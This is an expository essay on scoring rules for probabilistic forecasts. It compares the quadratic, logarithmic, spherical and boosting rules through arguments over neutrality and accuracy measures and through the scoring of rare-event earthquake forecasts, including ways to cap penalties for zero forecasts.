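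## Should a scoring rule treat opposite mistakes alike?

Neutrality is the only axiom in Selten's theorem that excludes the logarithmic rule, and Selten defended it as fairness between theories. Critics can answer that two mistakes of the same size may do different amounts of harm, and that calling them "the same size" already assumes a way of measuring mistakes.

### Fairness between two theories

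In the earlier example, one theory predicts that 50% of subjects will choose the first of two actions, the other predicts 99%, and exactly one theory is right. Over 100 subjects, the logarithmic rule gives the 50% theory an expected lead of 161 points if it is right, but gives the 99% theory only 64 if that one is right. The predictions differ by 49 percentage points in both cases, so there is no reason for the leads to differ. Under the quadratic rule, the right theory has an expected lead of 48 points in either case.

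The demand is modest, because it requires only that a mistake be judged equally bad when two theories exchange roles, without specifying how bad. It resembles the symmetry axiom, which few people dispute for outcomes with no natural order. If a theory's score shouldn't depend on which action the experimenter lists first, perhaps it also shouldn't depend on whether the theory's prediction lies near 50% or near 100%.

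Defenders of the logarithm can reply that the leads should be unequal because the evidence is unequal. If the 50% theory is right, it takes about three choices, on average, for the data to favour it by 100 to 1. If the 99% theory is right, it takes about seven. The experiment therefore exposes false confidence faster than false doubt, and a rule that awards equal leads does not reflect this difference.

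Equal expected leads also don't protect the two theories equally against a wrong verdict. Under the quadratic rule, the 99% theory wins if more than 74.5% of subjects choose the first action, which is halfway between the two predictions. Under the logarithmic rule, it needs more than 85.1%. With ten subjects, it therefore needs eight such choices under the quadratic rule and nine under the logarithmic one. The chance that the wrong theory wins is:

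| Rule | If 50% is true | If 99% is true |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 5.5% | 0.01% |
| Logarithmic | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The quadratic rule wrongly rejects the 50% theory nearly 500 times as often as the 99% theory. The logarithmic rule picks the theory with the higher likelihood, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other way of choosing between two exact theories has a smaller sum of these two error rates. So an experimenter who accepts Selten's premise that exactly one theory is right, and who wants to find out which, has a good reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

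The premise is rarely true, however. If the real share is 80%, theories that predict 50% and 99% are both wrong, and the experimenter has to decide which mistake is worse. The 99% prediction scores better under the quadratic rule because it is 19 points off, while the 50% prediction is 30 points off. The 50% prediction scores better under the logarithmic rule, with an expected loss of 0.19 against 0.43.

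### False confidence and false doubt

Calling a fair coin 99% certain to land heads seems worse than calling a 99% event a coin toss. A bettor who follows Kelly's scheme and makes the first mistake stakes 98% of their capital on heads at even odds. The geometric mean of their capital falls to about a fifth of its starting value after one toss and to less than 1% after three. A bettor who makes the second mistake stakes nothing, so they miss a large profit but keep their money.

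For other people, false doubt can be the worse mistake. Which mistake is worse for the frost farmers, who protect their crops when the forecast exceeds a threshold, depends on that threshold. A farmer with a threshold of 90% loses 0.40 on average by trusting a forecast of 99% when the true probability is 50%, and 0.09 by trusting 50% when the true probability is 99%. For a farmer with a threshold of 60%, the losses are 0.10 and 0.39. The two mistakes cause equal average losses across the whole population if the thresholds are spread evenly and everyone has the same amount at stake. Gamblers who reinvest everything are unusual, so their ruin doesn't show that false confidence is worse in general.

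Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, kept the truth fixed and compared two forecasts that miss it by the same amount in opposite directions, whereas neutrality swaps the forecast and the truth. Savage had remarked that reasons for choosing among proper rules must come from the ways real forecasters fall short of the ideal, and Machete complained that earlier comparisons had not pursued this idea.

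Suppose the true chance is 30%, and the forecasts are 40% and 20%. The expected losses are:

| Rule | Forecast 40% | Forecast 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.0216 | 0.0282 |
| Quadratic | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Spherical | 0.0127 | 0.0097 |

The 40% forecast is more uncertain than the truth and the 20% forecast is less uncertain, where uncertainty means entropy, the expected logarithmic penalty of a forecaster whose probabilities are correct. Machete proved that, for yes-or-no events, the logarithmic rule always gives the better expected score to the more uncertain of two such forecasts, the spherical rule always gives it to the less uncertain one, and the quadratic rule gives both the same expected score.

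The threshold weights explain the pattern. The forecast of 20% misleads farmers with thresholds between 20% and 30%, and the forecast of 40% misleads those between 30% and 40%. The logarithmic weight is larger in the lower band, and the spherical weight is larger in the upper one. The weights also show that Machete's comparison, like neutrality, singles out the quadratic rule for yes-or-no events. An error of $\gamma$ upwards costs $\int_0^\gamma t\,w(r+t)\,dt$, and an error of $\gamma$ downwards costs $\int_0^\gamma t\,w(r-t)\,dt$. If these are equal for every $\gamma$, differentiating gives

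$$w(r+\gamma) = w(r-\gamma).$$

Any two thresholds lie at equal distances from their midpoint, so if this holds for every truth $r$, the weight is the same everywhere.

The logarithmic rule doesn't always favour the less confident forecast. Machete also proved that if two forecasts err on the same side of the truth, the nearer one gets the better expected logarithmic score, even if it is more confident. If they err on opposite sides, the more confident forecast can still score better if it is close enough to the truth. With a truth of 30%, an error of 8.9 points towards zero is penalized as much as an error of 10 points towards 50%. This asymmetry grows near the ends of the scale, and the unbounded penalty is its extreme case. If the truth is 10%, a forecast of 20% has an expected logarithmic loss only 0.037 higher than a forecast of 10%, while a forecast of 0% has an infinite expected loss.

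The logarithmic rule's preference between two forecasts sometimes looks odd. If the true chance is 60%, forecasts of 90% and 30% are both 30 points off. The logarithmic loss is 0.31 for the 90% forecast and 0.19 for the 30% forecast, although only the 90% forecast is on the correct side of 50%. Someone who just wants to know which way to bet at even odds would do better with the 90% forecast.

Machete extended the results to densities. If the true density is lopsided and the errors on its two sides mirror each other, the logarithmic rule again favours the more uncertain of two forecasts with opposite errors, and the spherical rule favours the less uncertain one. The quadratic rule and the continuous ranked probability score treat the two forecasts equally. The continuous ranked probability score does so because its expected loss is the total squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve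 and the true one, which stays the same when every error changes sign.

Machete advises choosing a rule by the direction in which one would rather err. Machete recommends the spherical rule for inflation forecasts, because exaggerating the chance of extreme inflation could set off panic buying. Machete recommends the logarithmic rule for droughts in Britain, because water companies that underestimate the chance of drought may fail to restrict water use.

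This advice works only while the event is rare. The logarithmic rule penalises errors towards 50% less than equal errors away from it, so it is more lenient towards overstating a drought with a 5% chance but understating one with a 70% chance. A water company that always wants to err towards expecting drought needs a rule that puts more weight on low thresholds than on high ones, such as a suitable member of the beta family. Although the logarithmic rule is not neutral between opposite errors, it is symmetric in the sense that Winkler criticised, because exchanging "yes" and "no" does not change the scores.

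### Equal differences or equal ratios

Machete's comparison and Selten's axiom both measure mistakes in percentage points, but one can also measure them by odds. A true chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. One forecaster overstates the odds fourfold and says 1 to 1, or 50%. Another understates them fourfold and says 1 to 16, or 5.9%. The expected losses are:

| Rule | Forecast 50% | Forecast 5.9% |
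|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Logarithmic | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Boosting | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rule implicit in boosting, whose penalties are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ if the event happens and $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ if it doesn't, treats these two mistakes alike. If the forecast's odds are $k$ times the true odds, its expected loss is

$$L(p \mid r) = \sqrt{r(1-r)}\left(\sqrt{k} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} - 2\right),$$

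which is the same for $k$ and $1/k$. Yet its penalty for a confident miss is unbounded and grows much faster than the logarithmic one.

The boosting rule also passes a test much like neutrality. An honest forecaster who knows the true chance $r$ expects a penalty of $2\sqrt{r(1-r)}$. The expected loss divided by this amount depends only on $k$, so it stays the same when the forecast and the truth are swapped. In the example with 50% and 99%, the wrong theory's expected penalty exceeds the true theory's by 403%, whichever theory is true. Under the quadratic rule, the excess is 96% if the truth is 50% and 2,425% if the truth is 99%.

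So equal treatment of opposite mistakes counts against unbounded penalties only if the scorer compares absolute losses, as Selten did. A scorer who compares relative losses can apply the same idea of fairness and accept a rule that Selten would have found even worse than the logarithmic rule.

### The dispute over "effective" rules

Economists and decision theorists had already argued about whether scores should behave like distances. In *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, Friedman (1983) called a scoring rule effective if forecasts closer to the true distribution get better expected scores. He applied this condition to forecasts of foreign exchange rates.

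The condition matters when forecasters can't report exactly what they believe. Someone forecasting an exchange rate, for example, may have to choose from a limited set of distributions, such as bell curves, none of which matches their belief. Under a proper rule, reporting the exact belief is best, but properness doesn't determine which of the available curves is next best. An effective rule leads the forecaster to choose the curve nearest their belief.

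Nau (1985), in *Should Scoring Rules be “Effective”?*, replied to supporters of effectiveness that it adds only a kind of transitivity to strict properness. Nau found this requirement hard to justify by anything in a forecaster's behaviour, and also showed that the logarithmic rule is not effective, as Friedman had conjectured.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Take three forecasts for the same three outcomes: A is (60%, 30%, 10%), B is (30%, 10%, 60%) and C is (10%, 60%, 30%). The expected logarithmic losses are:

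| True distribution | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.76 | 0 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0 |

If these losses increased with some measure of distance, A would be nearer to B than to C, B nearer to C than to A, and C nearer to A than to B. The distance from A to B would then be smaller than itself, which is impossible. The quadratic rule gives every wrong forecast in the table a loss of 0.38.

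No forecaster gets contradictory advice from this cycle. Someone who believes A needs only the first row, which ranks the three reports consistently and puts the honest one first. The cycle appears only when we compare rows, and nobody holds two of these beliefs at once.

Not every distance has a proper scoring rule to match it. Nau showed that no effective rule exists for the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, and Gneiting and Raftery report the same for the largest difference and for the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of densities. Anyone with good reason to use one of these distances would have to give up either effectiveness or properness.

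Bickel points out that the logarithmic loss violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The quadratic loss violates it too, so it isn't strictly a distance either. For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic loss between 0% and 100% is 2, but the losses from 0% to 50% and from 50% to 100% add up to only 1. The square root of the quadratic loss is a true distance, which is enough for Friedman's condition because that condition depends only on the order of the losses.

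Nau's objection applies only partly to neutrality. Selten was grading theories, and an experimenter who doesn't know which of two theories is true may reasonably compare the loss if one is true with the loss if the other is. But the experimenter still has to explain why the two losses should be equal. Wanting scores to resemble distances is a weak reason, since Nau found little to justify it.

### The inaccuracy of a belief

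Symmetry also comes up in philosophy, in attempts to derive the laws of rational belief from the aim of being accurate. In 1998 Joyce argued that if someone's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some other set of beliefs would be more accurate whatever turned out to be true. The argument needs a measure of inaccuracy, and the choice of measure can matter. The chapter *Scoring rules* examines a version that uses the Brier score and finds that changing the score's exponent from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 undoes the proof.

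Aaron Bronfman raised a related difficulty. If several measures are acceptable, each may recommend a different replacement for the faulty beliefs, and a replacement that is better under one measure may be worse under another. Pettigrew answered by requiring the measure to be symmetric, which leaves only the Brier score. Joyce rejected the requirement and thought the argument didn't need it. Requiring symmetry fills a gap in the proof, but that doesn't show that a measure of accuracy must be symmetric.

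Leitgeb and Pettigrew gave a different argument for the quadratic measures in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I* (2010). They assumed that people should minimize the inaccuracy of their beliefs, and showed that every other measure can create dilemmas for someone trying to do so. They also accepted a surprising consequence for people whose evidence is uncertain.

Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, gives an example in which a car is behind a door. You are 95% sure that the car is blue, you give ghosts a probability of 0.05%, and you regard the two questions as independent. The door opens, and in fairly good light you become 99% sure that the car is red. If you then adopt the beliefs with the lowest expected Brier score, calculated from your old probabilities and subject to this new 99%, your probability for ghosts rises to 47%. Levinstein argued that this consequence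 is reason enough to reject the quadratic measures.

Before the door opened, "red car and ghosts" had a probability of 0.0025% and "red car and no ghosts" had 4.95%. Together they must now total 99%. The quadratic loss is a squared distance, so adding the same amount to each, about 47 percentage points, minimizes it. The logarithmic loss depends on ratios, so multiplying both by 20 minimizes it, which leaves the probability of ghosts at 0.05%. This update is Jeffrey conditionalization, the standard rule for uncertain evidence. Ordinary conditioning would also have left the probability of ghosts at 0.05% if you had become certain that the car was red.

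The quadratic method can also assign 0% to a possibility that the evidence hasn't ruled out. In another of Levinstein's examples, three possibilities start at 30%, 20% and 50%. When evidence raises the first to 80%, the method lowers the second to 0% and the third to 20%. Leitgeb and Pettigrew reply that 0% here means only the lowest possible confidence, and that it can rise again later. The logarithmic measure would give the 0% an infinite penalty, so updating with that measure never produces it.

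A defender of the Brier score could require that the evidence leave certain probabilities unchanged, such as the chance of ghosts given a red car. The quadratic measure then agrees with Jeffrey's rule. Levinstein considers this ad hoc, because a person who cares about accuracy shouldn't give some up merely to preserve old relationships among their beliefs. The defender could instead deny that we should use old beliefs to evaluate new ones, since the evidence has made the old ones out of date.

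Levinstein answers with an example of three people. Alice has your beliefs from before the door opened, Leopold has the beliefs that the quadratic method recommends afterwards, and Jeff has the beliefs that Jeffrey's rule recommends. Given Alice's beliefs, Leopold's expected quadratic loss is 1.33 and Jeff's is 1.77, so she must think Leopold is more accurate. But if she saw the car, she would reasonably adopt Jeff's beliefs. Under the logarithmic rule, Jeff's expected loss is 4.18 and Leopold's is infinite, because Leopold gives zero probability to there being both a blue car and ghosts.

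This bears on the reason for neutrality, though it doesn't mention neutrality by name. The quadratic loss is the same in both directions because it depends only on differences between probabilities, which is also why it penalizes raising 0.0025% to 47% no more than raising 4.95% to 52%. Anyone who finds the conclusion about ghosts absurd has a reason to doubt that differences are the right measure of how far apart two beliefs are.

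Pettigrew, who had defended symmetry, later accepted part of the criticism and came to favour a measure that is neither symmetric nor bounded. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* proves that essentially only one measure both gives the standard updating rules and supports Joyce's kind of argument. Apart from a constant, its penalty is $-\ln x + x$ for a belief of strength $x$ in something true and $x$ for the same belief in something false. The same penalties arise when every user pays the same for protection and the damage varies. When a person's probabilities add up to 1, the penalties sum to the logarithmic score plus a constant.

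According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, most epistemic utility arguments now assume only that the measure is strictly proper, so many philosophers avoid choosing whether it should treat opposite mistakes alike.

### What would settle it

A reason to want symmetry has to come from what the scorer will use the forecasts for. Theorems that assume symmetry, including the 2025 result in *Bias-variance decompositions*, can't justify it.

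Scorers can find out whether they have one by asking where they would switch from one wrong theory to another. Take again the predictions of 50% and 99%, and imagine the true share rising from 50%. At some point, 99% becomes the less serious mistake. The rules place that point as follows:

| Rule | True share at which 99% becomes the better forecast |
|---|---|
| Spherical | 70.4% |
| Quadratic | 74.5% |
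| Logarithmic | 85.1% |
| Boosting | 90.9% |

Among proper scoring rules, only the quadratic rule penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. This suits some purposes, such as predicting how many of 1,000 customers will choose a product. If 800 do, a prediction of 990 is 190 too high and a prediction of 500 is 300 too low. If a surplus costs as much as a shortage of the same size, 990 is the better prediction. Over- and under-confidence about a single customer are then equally bad, because only the total matters. Equal penalties would also be justified if the forecasts were used for decisions with evenly spread probability thresholds and equal stakes.

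Neither an experimenter who wants to know which theory the choices support nor someone who fears false certainty more than false doubt has such a reason. For them, using the halfway point reflects a preference for measuring mistakes in percentage points, and Selten's theorem is no reason to reject the logarithmic rule.

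## How much small probabilities matter when events are rare

Selten also objected that the logarithmic rule is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. In a laboratory experiment, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 may be equally good guesses at how often a subject presses the wrong key. But forecasts of floods or earthquakes consist mostly of small probabilities, and a tenfold difference can determine whether people prepare.

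### 1% against 0.1%

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance every day and another gives it a 0.1% chance. Under the logarithmic rule, the 0.1% forecaster gains $\ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905$ on the other each day the event doesn't happen and falls behind by $\ln 10 = 2.30$ when it does. One event cancels the gains from 254 days without one. Under the quadratic rule, the gain is 0.000198 and the loss is 0.0358, so one event cancels the gains from 181 days.

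The 1% forecaster beats the 0.1% forecaster under the logarithmic rule if the event happens on more than 0.39% of days, or 1 day in 255. Under the quadratic rule, the cut-off is 0.55%, or 1 day in 182, exactly halfway between the two forecasts. The forecaster who understated the risk therefore starts losing at a lower event frequency under the logarithmic rule.

Over 1,000 days, the two rules disagree only if the event happens four or five times. If the event's true chance is 1%, the quadratic rule picks the wrong forecaster 6.6% of the time and the logarithmic rule 1.0%. If the true chance is 0.1%, the figures are 0.06% and 1.9%. The logarithmic rule therefore protects better against understated risk, but it is more likely to reject, by chance, a forecaster who was right about a very low risk.

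The difference between the cut-offs is modest here, but it grows as the lower forecast falls:

| Forecasts compared | Quadratic cut-off | Logarithmic cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.39% |
| 1% and 0.01% | 0.505% | 0.22% |
| 1% and 0.001% | 0.5005% | 0.15% |
| 1% and 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

For the quadratic rule, all forecasts far below 1% are nearly the same forecast.

### Why quadratic averages look alike

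For an event with a true chance of 1%, the long-run average penalties are:

| Forecast | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0206 | 0.065 |
| 1% | 0.0198 | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.01996 | 0.070 |
| 0% | 0.0200 | infinite |

The best possible expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.0198, and a forecaster who always gives the event zero probability has an expected score of 0.0200. Both scores are low because the event is rare, so a low average is little evidence of skill. Over 1,000 days, the number of events typically differs from its expected value of 10 by about three. This moves everyone's average by about 0.006, nearly forty times the expected difference between the 1% and 0.1% forecasters. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) likewise warns that in small samples chance can push the average above its expected value.

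When events are rare, a single event can account for most of the total penalty under both rules. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% every day for 1,000 days and the event happens once. That day accounts for 87% of the total logarithmic penalty and 99.9% of the quadratic one. The quadratic penalty for that day is almost 2 for anyone who gave a low probability, so it mostly cancels when we compare forecasters. But the logarithmic penalty depends on how low a probability each forecaster gave, and that difference can decide the comparison.

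In the table, the quadratic rule ranks a forecast of 0% above one of 3%. In general, it gives zero a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this is wrong. If an event happens one time in ten, the quadratic rule ranks a forecast of 0 above one of 1/4, even though every occurrence proves the zero forecast wrong. Jewson has in mind users who can't say in advance what decisions they will make, and recommends that meteorologists replace the quadratic rule with the likelihood.

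Jewson also mistakenly states that the likelihood favours the forecast of 1/4 in every sample. If the event never happens in the sample, the forecast of zero has a likelihood of 1, which is higher than that of the 1/4 forecast. Short records of rare events often favour a forecast of zero, even when the true probability is above zero.

Researchers who study extremes tend to agree with Jewson. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) favors a logarithmic score over the Brier score, partly because the logarithmic score seems more sensitive to small probabilities.

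### One earthquake among thousands of empty cells

Seismologists cannot predict individual earthquakes, so they divide a region into cells and forecast the expected number of earthquakes above a certain magnitude in each. *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts* (Zechar and Zhuang, 2014) describes a Californian test in which modellers gave expected numbers for 314,962 combinations of place and magnitude over the years 2006 to 2010. Only 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more occurred, so over 99.99% of the combinations had none.

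The usual way to compare earthquake forecasts is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what happened in each cell. Holliday, Nanjo and colleagues (2005), in *Earthquake forecasting and its verification*, called this "overly sensitive to the least probable events". They imagined a forecast that is perfect for 99 earthquakes and gives zero probability to the hundredth. Its score is minus infinity, the same as that of a forecast that gives zero probability to all 100. Zechar and Zhuang retell the example with an "extraordinarily small" probability in place of the zero. That forecast loses to one that gives middling probabilities to all 100 earthquakes, which they find unsatisfying.

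Both are thought experiments, and how worrying they are depends on how small the last probability has to be. Suppose models A and B agree about the empty cells, and A gives every earthquake but one a higher probability than B does. A still wins unless it underrates the last earthquake, relative to B, by more than these factors:

| Number of earthquakes | A's probabilities 10% higher | A's probabilities twice as high |
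|---|---|---|
| 31 | 17 | 1 billion |
| 100 | 12,500 | $6 \times 10^{29}$ |

So one miss can't plausibly overturn a large advantage, even with 31 earthquakes, but it can easily overturn a small one. Competing earthquake models are often very similar, so their advantages over each other are often small.

Zechar and Zhuang proposed a bounded alternative, the parimutuel gambling score. In each cell, every model bets one unit, split between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to its probabilities. The models then share the pot in proportion to what they bet on the actual outcome, so no model can lose more than one unit per cell. On the Californian forecasts that included aftershocks, this score ranked the model by Holliday's group first and one by Helmstetter and colleagues second. An earlier comparison based on likelihood had ranked the two in the opposite order. Neither difference was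 statistically significant.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2022) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that the gambling score is improper when three or more models take part. Suppose the true chance of an earthquake in each cell is 0.1% and three models forecast 0%, 0.1% and 0.5%. Their expected gains per cell are 0.0010, 0.0005 and −0.0015, so the 0% forecast has twice the expected gain of the correct one. The 0.5% forecast raises the average bet on "earthquake", and forecasts below the average gain in the many cells where no earthquake happens. With only two models, the score is proper and, for a single cell, gives the same expected ranking as the quadratic rule.

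Seismologists had already used the score, along with two others, to weight the models behind Italy's national seismic hazard map. The case shows that a score with a limited penalty can still be improper, so anyone who shares Selten's worry needs a rule that is both bounded and proper.

### How much data separates two models

Serafini and colleagues also asked how often a test would choose either of two competing models. They imagined 10,000 cells with the same chance of an earthquake, which one model put at 0.1% and the other at a third of that. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the expected difference in score and chose a model only if the interval excluded zero. With the quadratic rule, this test chooses the higher forecast only if at least 13 cells have earthquakes, and with the logarithmic rule only if at least 12 do. With either rule, it chooses the lower forecast only if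 no more than one cell has an earthquake.

| Truth | Rule | Chooses the right model | Chooses the wrong model | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Quadratic | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| 0.1% | Logarithmic | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |
| 0.033% | Quadratic | 15% | under 0.01% | 85% |
| 0.033% | Logarithmic | 15% | under 0.01% | 85% |

Although one model's rate is three times the other's, 10,000 cells are usually too few to tell them apart. The choice of rule matters much less than the shortage of earthquakes. If we ignore the confidence intervals and compare only the scores, the rules always favor the same model here. The higher forecast scores better if seven or more cells have earthquakes, and the lower one scores better otherwise.

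The rules begin to differ at 20,000 cells. When the higher rate is true, the same method detects it 53% of the time with the logarithmic rule and 36% with the quadratic rule. When the lower rate is true, the figures are 35% with the logarithmic rule and 50% with the quadratic. With 100,000 cells, the method finds the right model at least 95% of the time with either rule. The logarithmic rule is therefore better at detecting an understated risk and worse at detecting an overstated one, but only at intermediate sample sizes, because neither rule can distinguish the models with few data and both can with many.

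For a more realistic test, Serafini and colleagues treated a published five-year forecast for Italy, with 8,993 cells, as the truth. They compared it with copies that multiplied every probability by the same factor. A copy with probabilities a thousand times too low scored better under the quadratic rule than one with probabilities four times too high, and the logarithmic rule reversed that ranking. They recommend matching the rule to the task. The logarithmic rule may suit forecasts that trigger alarms, where false reassurance can lead to deaths, and the quadratic rule may suit tasks such as weighting models in a combined forecast.

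### The Italian forecasts

Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models*, tested real Italian forecasts against real earthquakes. On 5,514 days between 2005 and 2020, three models and two weighted averages of them forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each of the 8,993 cells over the next seven days. For expected counts, the counterpart of the logarithmic rule is the Poisson score, $x - y\ln x$, where $x$ is the forecast and $y$ the count. Lower is better for both scores:

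| Model | Poisson score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| LRWA (weighted average) | 2.69 | 0.8421 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| SMA (weighted average) | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 |

The quadratic scores differ by less than 1% and the Poisson scores by about 12%. The winner changes only because the top two models swap places.

The swap occurs because the two scores weight thresholds differently. The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally, while the Poisson score gives a threshold $\theta$ the weight $1/\theta$. LM did best at the higher thresholds and LRWA did well throughout. Brehmer and colleagues consider the Poisson score more relevant because anyone deciding on precautions from short-term earthquake forecasts has to act when the expected number of earthquakes is very small. This is a factual claim about users, and the same kind of claim could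 have supported Selten if the users had been different.

Even so, a test on the Poisson scores found no significant difference between LRWA and LM ($p = 0.12$). LRWA's advantage was only about 0.05 points per earthquake. Each earthquake counts in about seven overlapping weekly forecasts, so the 15 years of data contained only about 260 separate earthquakes. The test easily detected the difference between LG and LM, since LG trailed by 0.93 points per earthquake.

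### Knowledge or luck

Tiny probabilities decided two comparisons in one study, for opposite reasons. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) compared models of weekly earthquake counts in 17 large cells covering the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. From 2019 to 2023, a neural network's error, measured by Poisson deviance, was 3.4% lower than a simple linear model's. Poisson deviance is twice the gap between a forecast's Poisson log score and a perfect forecast's.

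The network's whole advantage over the linear model came from one of 4,420 cell-weeks. The cell had no earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more from 2010 to 2019, so the linear model's estimate for it fell to $10^{-9}$, the lowest value the calculation allowed. In April 2020 two earthquakes struck there in one week and added 81.7 to the model's total deviance. If the lowest allowed value had been $10^{-6}$, they would have added 54. Without that cell-week, the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model.

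This closely resembles Selten's example of a theory whose formula produces an absurdly small number that no evidence supports. Under a squared-error score, the week would hardly have mattered, because a forecast of 0.01 earthquakes is also off by about two.

Alim also found a problem with ETAS, the standard statistical model of aftershocks, in which every earthquake can trigger more. The usual version treats weekly counts as Poisson, which makes busy weeks very unlikely. Over 144 test weeks, the expected number of cell-weeks with three or more earthquakes was 0.72, but six occurred, in five different weeks. Adding one parameter for extra variability raised the expected number to 4.45 and improved the average log score from 0.181 to 0.171. Poisson forecasts failed again on data from 2024 to September 2026 that Alim had not used to develop the models. In this case the logarithmic rule rewarded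 a more realistic model, because earthquakes do cluster.

A short calculation helps to tell such cases apart. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities $r_i$ are exactly right and a rival's are $p_i$. The average ratio of the rival's likelihood to the forecaster's is

$$\sum_i r_i \cdot \frac{p_i}{r_i} \le 1,$$

and this stays true over any number of events. A positive quantity whose average is at most 1 can reach $K$ with a probability of at most $1/K$. So a rival can get 4.6 points ahead by luck at most 1% of the time, and 11.5 points ahead at most once in 100,000. A huge logarithmic deficit is therefore almost never bad luck. It shows that one of the forecaster's probabilities was wrong.

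The linear model was certainly mistaken about one cell, but that does not show that its other probabilities were wrong, and the network was no better elsewhere. Luck determined which mistake came to light, and the network may have had errors in cells where nothing happened. Alim's check of repeating the comparison without the decisive week is sensible. If the winner changes, the data have revealed a bad probability but not which model is better overall.

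It can be hard to tell which situation applies. In another Californian test, several combined models failed to beat a simple model based on past small earthquakes. Bayona and Savran's conference abstract, *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California*, mainly blamed two bursts of earthquakes, in 2016 and 2019, to which every model had given exceptionally low probabilities. The published study, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, mainly blamed instability in the way the models were combined.

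### What a larger sample does

In the laboratory example, one strange choice put theory A 11.5 points ahead of theory B, which predicted ordinary choices better, by 0.020 points each. If the strange choice occurs once in 300 decisions, it gives A an average advantage of 0.038 points per decision, and A wins. Now suppose the experimenter collects 30,000 decisions. If the strange choice was a fluke and never recurs, that advantage shrinks to 0.0004 points per decision and B wins easily. If subjects really make it once in 300 decisions, it occurs about 100 times, the advantage stays at 0.038, and B should lose on any measure that counts large prediction errors.

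A larger sample can therefore distinguish a chance event from a real flaw in the forecast, which Selten's small experiments could not do. But the events have to be reasonably independent. Seven of the 31 Californian earthquakes happened within five days in April 2010, beginning with a magnitude 7.2 shock just across the Mexican border, so the test provided less information than 31 independent earthquakes would have.

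Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025) found the same dependence on data in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, which compared two versions of ETAS on earthquakes in south-western China, month by month from 2000 to 2023. The version that let the background rate vary from place to place clearly did better when they included smaller, more frequent earthquakes. When they counted only the larger ones, random fluctuations dominated. The ranking also depended on how they scored months with more earthquakes than any of their 100,000 simulations had produced. They attribute some of these cases to the model itself, which can give almost no probability to a great earthquake if the records used to fit it contain none like it.

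## What scorers do about forecasts of zero

Someone in a real contest will eventually enter 0% for something that then happens, so organisers who want to keep the logarithmic score modify it. Some set a minimum score, some adjust forecasts before scoring them, and some refuse extreme forecasts. Only some of these changes leave the rule proper.

### Four ways to cap the penalty

Suppose a scorer of yes-or-no events wants no penalty larger than 4.61, the logarithmic penalty for a forecast of 1%. The table shows which report gets the best expected score under each repair:

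| Repair | Belief 0.5% | Belief 2% | Belief 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise any score below ln 0.01 to ln 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Score forecasts below 1% as 1% and above 99% as 99% | anything from 0% to 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Mix each forecast with a 2% share of a 50–50 forecast | 0% | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| Accept only entries from 1% to 99% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

The first repair, flooring the score, is the simplest and the least sound. Consider someone who believes the event has probability $r$. If they report zero, they score $\ln 0.01$ if the event happens and $\ln 1 = 0$ if it doesn't, so they expect $r \ln 0.01$. If they report $r$, they expect $r \ln r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. Reporting zero is better when

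$$r \ln\frac{r}{0.01} < -(1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

When $r$ is small, the right-hand side is close to $r$. The condition then becomes $\ln(r/0.01) < 1$, so $r$ must be less than $0.01e$, or about 2.7% (the exact cut-off is 2.68%). The same argument works for any floor, so anyone whose belief is less than about $e$ times the floor probability gains by reporting zero.

The gains from saying 0% are small. On average, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% gains 0.010, one who believes 2% gains 0.006, and one who believes 3% loses 0.003. But the floor still pushes forecasters towards a number they don't believe, which Brier wanted scores to avoid.

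### Why clipping works and flooring doesn't

Clipping changes the forecast instead of the score. The scorer treats 0% as 1% and 100% as 99%, then applies the logarithm. A forecaster who reports zero still scores $\ln 0.01$ if the event happens, as with the floor. If the event doesn't happen, they score $\ln 0.99$, or about −0.01, instead of the 0 they would get with the floor.

The logarithmic rule stays proper when reports are clipped to between 1% and 99%, but it is no longer strictly proper. A report outside that range gets the same score as the nearest limit, so the forecaster is in effect choosing among reports from 1% to 99%. If their belief lies strictly between those limits, the honest report is the only best one. If they believe 1% or less, the expected score improves as the report falls to 1% and then stays flat, so every report from 0% to 1% is equally good. Flores and colleagues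 prove that clipping has the same effect on any strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events.

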